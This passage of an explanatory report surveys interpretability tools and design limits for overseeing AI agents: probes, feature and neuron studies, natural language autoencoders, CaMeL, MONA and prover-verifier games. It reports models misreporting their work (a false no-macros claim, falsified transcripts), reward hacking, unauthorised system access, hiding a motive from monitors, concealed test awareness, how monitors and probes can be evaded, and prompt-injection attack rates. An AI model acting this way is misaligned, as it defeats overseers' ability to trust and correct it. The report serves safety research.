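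Harmful acts that need few steps and little written thought are the hardest for both kinds of monitor to catch. AISI's action-only monitor did worst in the sandbox that was easiest to escape. Reading the AI's reasoning may not help either, since AISI found that, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Clearing the accounting tables takes one command and hardly any thought, so making the agent's connection read-only would prevent it better than adding a third monitor.

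## Can interpretability explain an AI well enough to replace limits?

A monitor has little to read when an agent can do serious damage with one command and almost no written reasoning. Interpretability tools might still find the reason for the command in the model's computation. If they could reliably show that the retailer's agent would never discard refunds or wipe the accountants' corrections, the engineer would have less need for a read-only connection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a similar goal in a 2025 essay. The Sequence's *The Need for AI Interpretability* reports that he wanted tools by 2027 that could reliably reveal what happens inside a model. He thought it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how such autonomous systems work.

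As a language model processes each token, its layers pass along lists of thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers have three main ways to interpret them. The readings in the table are invented.

| Method | What it gives the overseer | In the repair job |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one property chosen in advance | The score for deception rises as the agent edits the script |
| Decomposition | A list of active parts, each with a label | The parts labelled "refunds", "failing tests" and "deletion" are active |
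| Translation | A few sentences of text | "Planning to drop the refund rows so that the tests pass" |

### Probes

To build a probe for deception, researchers collect examples in which a model deceives someone and examples in which it doesn't. They record the activations at one layer and find the direction in which the two groups differ.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and averaged (4, 1) when the model is deceiving someone and (1, 1) when it isn't. The difference is (3, 0). The probe multiplies each number in a new activation by the matching number in this difference, then adds the results. The two averages score 12 and 3, so the researchers might set the alarm to go off above 7.5, halfway between them. An activation of (3, 2) scores 9 and sets off the alarm.

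Real activations are much longer, but the sum is still quick to compute, so a company can run a probe while the agent works. OpenAI's monitoring now includes classifiers that run on the model's internal activity at every token.

Researchers test a probe on examples they did not use to build it. A good result shows that the probe can separate two sets of examples, such as deceptive and honest ones, but the sets may differ in more than one way. If all the deceptive examples were role-play, the probe may have learned to detect role-play rather than deception. Differences in format may have affected Heidari and colleagues' signal of test awareness in the same way.

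*LatentQA*, a paper on reading activations, points out that a probe usually returns only a number or a single token, which limits what it can capture. A deception probe would probably miss an agent that sincerely mistakes refunds for faulty rows. False alarms also add up when a probe reads every token. A probe that wrongly fires on one token in 100,000 will raise about ten false alarms in a million-token transcript.

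### Features and neurons

Researchers can use decomposition to break an activation into parts without choosing a property in advance. The obvious parts are neurons. In a language model, each neuron of the kind researchers usually study adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by an amount that depends on the input, to a running total that later layers use.

For years, most researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts to study, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

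Researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of "features":

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the activation, each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's strength. Nearly all the strengths are zero, so only a few features are active at once. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

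An overseer can use these labels to search for problems she hadn't anticipated. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" that became active when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Anthropic flagged training transcripts in which such features were unusually active, and found cases of manipulation and of bypassing security.

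Researchers check a decomposition by measuring how closely the sum of its features matches the original activation. They can also switch a feature off and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect from the feature's label. But the label is an interpretation of examples, and a feature labelled "guilt" doesn't show that the model feels guilt. The dictionary may also lack a feature for the concept that matters.

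In 2026, several groups went back to studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimated how many jobs each half has in Qwen3-32B, an open model. About 90% of the halves had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% had two related jobs. He and his colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

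Cammarata argues that many neurons that appear to mix unrelated concepts are generalising. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", where the two letters are never adjacent. The neuron for cats and cars detected a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a stricter judge might count as separate jobs. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough indication. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. In the same report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than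 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Work at Anthropic supports part of Cammarata's case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but the same neuron can play different roles at different times. One neuron adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the Gospel writer. They also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact.

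Cammarata and Hilton could both be roughly right, because someone can know what each part does without knowing how the parts together produce a decision. Models use many parts for each token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 8% or so of one model's expert neurons on each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same tolerance to 23 open models. Within each family of ordinary models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

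If researchers failed to understand 3% of those 286,000 neurons, about 8,600 unexplained neurons would contribute to every token. The researchers would also have to work out how the other 277,000 combine. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate itself.

### Translating activity into text

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, produces an explanation that anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the writer for

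−‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, so a description earns more when it allows a closer reconstruction. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect, the finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers trained both copies on ordinary summaries. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

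The researchers also tested whether a description captured something the model was using. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet, the NLA indicated that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's internal activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

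NLAs have already revealed things that a model did not write down. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to do a training task without macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The NLA's output described the model as thinking about how to mislead a grader, though the model had written nothing about this. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's output suggested that the model had decided the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

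The tool can also detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, NLA descriptions showed such suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. In ordinary conversations, the figure was under 1%. Measured suspicion fell when the researchers made tests more realistic, as one would expect of a sound measure. But in a blackmail scenario, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model stated openly, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response. The percentages are therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model suspects it is being tested.

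NLAs also produce false statements. One description of the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. A reader can check a quotation against the text, but can't check a claim about what the model was thinking this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring over several tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend confirming anything important by another method.

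They also tried the tool in an auditing game. The game used a model that had been secretly trained in earlier work to exploit flaws in a reward model, the AI that scores answers during training. This motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the motive behind it.

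### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work. On December 3, 2026, it announced that it now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that a complete account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text has proved tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on such tools, though the team does not think the tools are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence.

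Another reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents, and the findings often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar choice a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for testing methods on concrete safety problems instead of pursuing complete understanding. One of his reasons was that, in Anthropic's work on test awareness, the simple method of adjusting a model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

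The UK AI Security Institute reached a compatible judgement in May 2026. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues describe white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. They note that simple probes are entering production, while companies use the more advanced tools experimentally in audits.

### Could an explanation justify broad access?

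Suppose the engineer wants to give the repair agent write access to every system because interpretability tools have shown no sign that it would misuse it. Her argument needs four premises:

1. The explanation covers everything that could lead the agent to do serious harm.
2. It remains correct in situations that nobody has examined.
3. It remains correct after the developer trains the model further.
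4. Someone can act on a warning before the harm happens.

The explanation doesn't have to cover the whole model. The engineer needs to know what would make the agent delete records, but not how it writes couplets. Present tools still leave large gaps. An NLA that scores 0.7 misses 30% of the variation in the activations, and the missing part could include whatever determines whether the agent repairs a row or deletes it. Like the general explanations in the lending study, an NLA learns to summarise what matters on average, which may not be what the overseer is worried about. The results also depend on which layer the NLA reads. In the auditing game, explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer included specific habits but never the motive.

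A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the agent has no hidden motive. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that it has one, and the audit would detect an existing motive 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8.6%. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 essay, argues that errors in the best tools rule out very confident conclusions even if the model hides nothing.

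In new situations, an explanation should be more useful than a record of good behaviour, because people who understand a mechanism can predict what it will do in cases nobody has tested. Researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA and a second method both indicated that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. An engineer who knew this could predict that the agent might ignore a surprising row count from the database, even though nobody had tested it on databases.

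But researchers check their explanations on the texts they have, and an agent with broad access will face situations it never encountered in the sandbox. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) welcomes Goodfire's neuron research but notes that people wanted interpretability partly because models can behave in new ways in unexpected situations. It also says that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's techniques work on leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

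An explanation of an AI can remain useful after further training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that fine-tuning, a short round of additional training, reuses functions that neurons already had. Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the model. A company could therefore update its explanation instead of starting again, as long as it repeated the comparison after every change.

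Developers sometimes use "unlearning" to try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and the model then does worse on tests of that knowledge. In the same work, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An overseer who trusted the test scores might relax a restriction that was still necessary, and looking at the neurons could prevent that mistake.

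Training a model against interpretability tools is a greater danger. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model might learn to deceive without activating the probe, much as OpenAI's penalised agent stopped mentioning its cheating. In a comment on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one reader notes that AI control research usually assumes such detection methods will fail and relies mostly on what "the AI can't do", because training pressure is less likely to undermine that.

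The most detailed explanations take the longest to produce. A probe could score the command that clears the accounting tables before the command runs. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads. At 300 tokens per activation, explaining every token of a million-token transcript would take 300 million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for large-scale monitoring. The engineer could use a fast probe to choose which activations the NLA explains, but the NLA would then skip anything the probe missed.

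Interpretability tools also have to be running before something goes wrong. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) points out that nobody read the models' internals during the attack on Hugging Face, as far as the published reports show. Afterwards, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators had to rely mostly on transcripts, some of which the agents had falsified.

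Shortfalls in the four premises compound. Suppose the explanation covers 95% of the agent's potential misbehaviour, is right about 95% of that in new situations, still holds for 95% of the remainder after training, and leads to timely action in 95% of the rest. The company would prevent 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the misbehaviour. In the break-even example with a misbehaviour rate of 1 in 100, the broad agent was the better choice only if the company prevented more than 91%. To reach that level, each premise would have to hold about 97.7% of the time, which is far higher than the auditing game suggests for completeness alone.

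The threshold is much lower if the agent rarely misbehaves, and a strong explanation could be one reason to believe that. Interpretability might therefore justify broader access even if it doesn't catch each harmful act as it happens. This still depends on the first three premises, and on evidence that the agent's motives are good, not just a failure to find bad ones.

### What present safety arguments rest on

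Anthropic has some of the most advanced interpretability tools and full access to its own models, so its safety arguments are a good test of how well understanding a model can support claims that it is safe today. In its August 2026 risk report, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low" as of July, up from "very low". METR reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20.

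METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

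Like a sandbox, a model's limited capability protects people whatever the model intends. But this protection can disappear without anyone breaking through it, because developers are working to make their models more capable. If it did, Anthropic could keep the same low rating only with better safeguards or better evidence about its models' motives.

For now, Anthropic is strengthening both interpretability and limits. After its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, its first priority was to fix containment and monitoring. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of defence. Its interpretability researchers helped explain why the models had acted as they did, but Anthropic still paused its cyber evaluations while it rebuilt the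 barriers.

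## Which limits make an AI easier to understand, and what do they cost?

Interpretability researchers try to explain models that developers built with little regard for whether anyone could understand them. Developers can instead limit a model's design, or the form in which an agent works, so that there is less to explain. Such a limit helps overseers with both restriction and understanding, as least privilege did for Saltzer's auditors, but it usually reduces performance somewhat.

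### Models simple enough to read

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. An explanation of a complex model has to leave something out, or it would be as complex as the model, and what it omits may be what matters. A short formula or list of rules needs no separate explanation, because the formula or rules themselves determine the decision.

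The retailer could use a rule that any row with a negative amount and no customer number is a refund. The engineer can read this rule in seconds, notice that it misses refunds recorded as positive amounts, and correct it. The accuracy lost by using a readable model depends on how simple the model has to be. In the lending study, a weighted sum of five variables was clearly less accurate than the complex score, but a weighted sum of all 518 variables was nearly as accurate. Anyone can look up a weight in the larger formula, but few people could say what all 518 weights do together.

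Readable models can't replace the agent, because no short formula can repair an unfamiliar script, but they can handle some of its decisions. If the agent has to call the refund rule instead of judging each row, the engineer fully understands how it identifies refunds, even if the rest of its work is still hard to understand.

### Plans written before the data arrives

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes an agent's plan readable. Its purpose is to stop prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works:

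1. A planning model sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes the plan as a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step involves untrusted text, such as an email, a second model without tools reads it. The interpreter stores this model's answer as a value that the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks the labels against the company's policies before each tool call.

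An instruction planted in an email can still corrupt a value in a CaMeL plan or affect which of its existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. This limit also lets the overseer read every kind of action the agent might take before it takes any. For example, the engineer can see and object to a branch that drops rows without a customer number. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. A CaMeL plan also binds the agent to its steps.

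The plan is less informative about the values. The instruction "Drop the rows that the reading model marks as faulty" is clear, but it doesn't show which rows the model will mark. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some Python features make plans hard for software to analyse before they run. *CaMeLoT* proposes checking plans in advance with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A company could then require every plan to back up the accounting tables before clearing them.

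*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks, with one agent delegating work to several others. Running CaMeL on every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt.

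To measure the benefit, Peters-Gill and colleagues used a different set of tasks containing planted instructions, with 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all of the improvement came from two older models. The newer models had little room to improve on this test, though the researchers caution that attacks designed to adapt to a model might succeed more often.

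Whether CaMeL is worth using therefore depends on how often an agent meets an attack. In the earlier break-even example, the broad agent did work worth 10 per job and could do harm of 10,000. If CaMeL made it fail on an extra 13.4% of jobs, the company would lose 1.34 per job. If CaMeL also cut the attack success rate by 1.5 percentage points, as it did for Fable 5, it would save an average of 150 on each job that met an attack. The savings would then exceed the losses if more than about 1 job in 110 met an attack. That is plausible for an agent that reads strangers' emails, but less so for one that reads only the retailer's own logs.

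All the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. The first agent correctly treated a piece of text as data, then included it in a request to a second agent, which trusted the whole request. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, any such team with a source of untrusted data can fail in this way on some task. Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately, which the interpreter enforces. This stopped every attack in the test but lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, or by under 1 point for the two strongest models.

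CaMeL would be a poor fit for the nightly repair, because the planning model would have to decide how to fix the fault before learning what it was. The engineer could instead request one plan that only reads the logs and reports the cause, then a second plan for the repair. This is slower, but it gives her a chance to recognise the refunds before anything changes.

### Rewarding steps that an overseer can judge

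A limit in training can also keep an agent to plans that people understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from a whole task, so a model can learn a harmless-looking first step that sets up a cheat later. MONA trains each step only on

immediate reward + approval

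where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but training favours only those whose steps make sense to the overseer beforehand.

Suppose the retailer's agent writes tests for its repair and then the repair itself. A reviewer scores thorough tests at 0.8 and flimsy ones at 0.7. The agent's repair then passes 60% of the thorough tests, or all of the flimsy ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the reviewer's score, which gives 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.7 for flimsy ones, so the agent learns to write flimsy tests. MONA uses only the reviewer's score to train the test-writing step, so the agent learns to write thorough tests.

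Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. After ordinary training, the model wrote easy tests and poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA did worse on its own tests but better on good tests that the researchers held back. A company that looked only at the scores on the model's own tests would have thought MONA made the model worse.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, but it still used nationality, which it had learned to convey through the tone of the summary. Its performance dropped sharply when the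 researchers changed only the nationality on an application. This change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game after one box, but the agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the published data that an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. An agent trained with MONA never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

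However, that agent was trained with perfect approval, calculated from a strategy already known to be good. Heath replaced this with approval learned from examples, which is closer to what a company would have. The best agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low rate may be due more to the short training than to the imperfect approval.

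MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseers don't recognise. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have found that move difficult, if not impossible, to discover. The method gives up the benefit of some of the agent's knowledge to prevent the agent from using it against the overseer's wishes. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can usually still detect and fix cheating in them.

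Under MONA, an agent can still cheat within a single step, for example by writing a program that returns the answers the tests expect. It can also gain by persuading the reviewer that a bad step is good. Approval has to be based on a prediction of how well a step will work, rather than on its results. Basing approval in the loan experiment on the decisions another model made from the summaries brought back the hidden use of nationality. Relying on predictions makes MONA expensive, because a good prediction may require an expert's time, while companies can often measure results automatically.

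### Solutions that people can check

A developer can also train a model to write answers that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses this way in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its answers improved, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from before the training.

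The researchers then set up a game between this large model, the prover, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its computing power. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. Each new verifier trained partly on the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds, so it became harder to fool.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge those written before it. But the prover had gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained solely for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model.

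Kim and Lee avoided nearly all of the tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, and a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier could check them. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained by a method like the one from 2024. The comparison may overstate the translator's advantage, because the older method did not let its model reason before writing the solution. Kim and Lee also used small models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

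An overseer may also learn less from a translation than she thinks. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, even by different reasoning. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a proof's soundness doesn't depend on how it was found. But a translator could show the engineer that a new script passes every test without revealing that the agent dropped the refunds to make it pass. Kirchner and colleagues use "legibility" only for how easily someone can check a solution, which they distinguish from explaining how the model reasoned. An overseer worried about an agent's motives needs both a solution she can check and an explanation of how the agent reached it.

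### Text and its more efficient rivals

Agents now mostly store memories and communicate with one another in text, which Taylor lists among the properties that support oversight, but what they write can be false. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file named after the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days. People could read the messages and files and repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but the search ended only when a person stepped in.

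A stricter format can be more informative than free text. In one of the report's hypothetical examples, a company's chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is leaving from head office if the request is a sentence, but stops and asks if it is a form with a blank field. According to the report, such forms are among the most effective ways to prevent errors from spreading between agents. The repair agent could similarly be required to state how many rows it deleted, and the database could check the number.

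Text also carries little information per token, which gives developers a reason to abandon it. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 64,000. A model could feed such a vector directly into its next step instead of choosing a token and reading it back. Much of the capacity would probably go unused, but the model could carry forward far more of its working, including several possible answers it had not yet chosen between. The overseer would have no text to read and would have to rely on interpretability tools to find out what the vectors meant. Agents that exchanged vectors instead of text would create the same problem.

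The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether models that reason in vectors instead of text will become dominant. The report advises developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible. It also warns about models that keep learning between sessions by changing their own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An engineer can read and correct a text file of an agent's memories, but she can't do that with a change spread across billions of weights.

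Communication between agents can also become unreadable without any change in design. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how agents that work together may drift towards shorthand because it is efficient, even if they have no reason to hide anything. This can happen gradually, so an audit that once worked may stop working without anyone noticing. The report says training can have a similar effect on a single model, and cites as an example the tendency to produce illegible reasoning discussed in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.

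The report calls this a trade-off between legibility and capability. Part of its concern is that a company might accept less readable agents before it has another way to oversee them. One remedy is to let agents use an efficient format but require a readable justification with each message. This preserves performance, but the justification may not match the reasoning behind the message. A company that needs to know what its agents told each other would do better to accept slower, readable messages, at least for high-stakes work.

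### An AI that explains but does not act

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a much broader limit in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would lack agency, meaning it would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, which people are meant to be able to examine. Another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would provide estimates of uncertainty.

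The retailer could ask a Scientist AI why the nightly job fails, and it might give a 90% probability that missing customer numbers are the cause. An engineer would still have to fix the problem. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail for agents. If it estimated a 3% chance that a command would permanently destroy data and the company's limit was 1%, the company's software would block the command. A third use is research into how to build smarter AIs safely, which they consider particularly dangerous to attempt with agents.

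One objection is that companies want work done as well as explained. A retailer whose competitors use agents may be unwilling to pay an engineer to carry out every repair. The guardrail partly addresses this objection, but the company is then using an agent again, and the agent's safety depends on the guardrail's estimates.

It might also be easy to turn a Scientist AI into an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal, take that action and report the result back to it. Keeping it non-agentic would therefore require limits on how people use it as well as on how developers train it.

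Agency might also emerge in training. A system rewarded for accurate predictions could learn to give answers that make its predictions come true. To reduce this risk, Bengio and colleagues propose a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. They also suggest restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The system then has no incentive to influence events through that answer.

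Even without agency, the AI could give explanations that are wrong or too complicated for anyone to check. Armstrong and colleagues' concern about an Oracle AI also applies, since people act on answers and a persuasive mistake can do harm. The proposal makes the most sense when a person can test the explanation before relying on it. For example, the engineer could check whether the failing rows lack customer numbers.

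### Which limits inform an overseer?

These cases suggest that limiting the form of an AI's work, or closing channels that nobody reads, tends to help overseers understand the AI, but that limits which only suppress visible signs of misbehavior tend to mislead them. An engineer can tell from a CaMeL plan what the agent might do because the agent can't act outside the plan. OpenAI's penalty on incriminating reasoning removed the evidence of cheating but left the agent able to cheat.

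Kirchner and colleagues' study tests the rule, because they also trained a prover only to convince the verifier, with no reward for being correct. In early rounds, fewer than 20% of its answers were correct by the end of training. When they rewarded correct answers as well, the same kind of verifier helped make solutions easier for people to judge. Requiring an AI's work to look checkable can therefore be misleading unless something else confirms the result.

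Some limits on form make a model harder to understand. In Kaufmann and colleagues' coin task, a penalty on length led the model to use abbreviations that hid its reasoning. If a form leaves too little room for the reasoning, the model will be under pressure to compress it. Closing a channel that no one reads can also fail if it leaves another one open, as happened when OpenAI tightened its package service.

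The loan experiment is harder to classify. The monitor's lack of alarms was misleading, but the penalty for mentioning nationality may not explain it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it indirectly. The researchers suspect that it was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. Training can therefore penalize a sign of a motive in a model that hides the motive for other reasons.

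A company could test the rule by running the same agent on the same repairs with and without a limit. It would plant some faults, give engineers each version's record, and ask them what the agent did and why. The engineers should make fewer mistakes if the limit helps them understand the agent, and more mistakes with the same confidence if it misleads them. The company should compare only repairs that both versions completed, because an agent that gives up on the hard ones will look easier to understand than it is.

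## What do outsiders lose when access to an AI is restricted?

The retailer's engineer can require a readable plan from the agent, but she can't inspect the model behind it, which runs on its developer's servers. Developers limit who may use a model, read its reasoning or study it. These limits apply to people, so the model remains just as capable. The developer's own staff may understand it as well as before, but everyone else has to take more on trust.

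| Limit on people | What it helps prevent | What outsiders can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps a model for internal use | Misuse by customers, copying by competitors | Customers and researchers cannot test the model, and regulators may not know what it is doing |
| The developer hides the model's reasoning | Copying, harmful text reaching customers | Customers cannot see why an agent acted, and researchers and regulators cannot test claims about its reasoning |
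| The developer gives evaluators partial access | Leaks of trade secrets and dangerous details | Readers cannot examine all the evidence behind the evaluators' conclusions |

### Models that stay inside the company

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected companies to use their best systems to automate their own research, and to release less so that competitors could not catch up.

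By November 2026, safety had become another reason to hold models back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through products for fields such as science and business.

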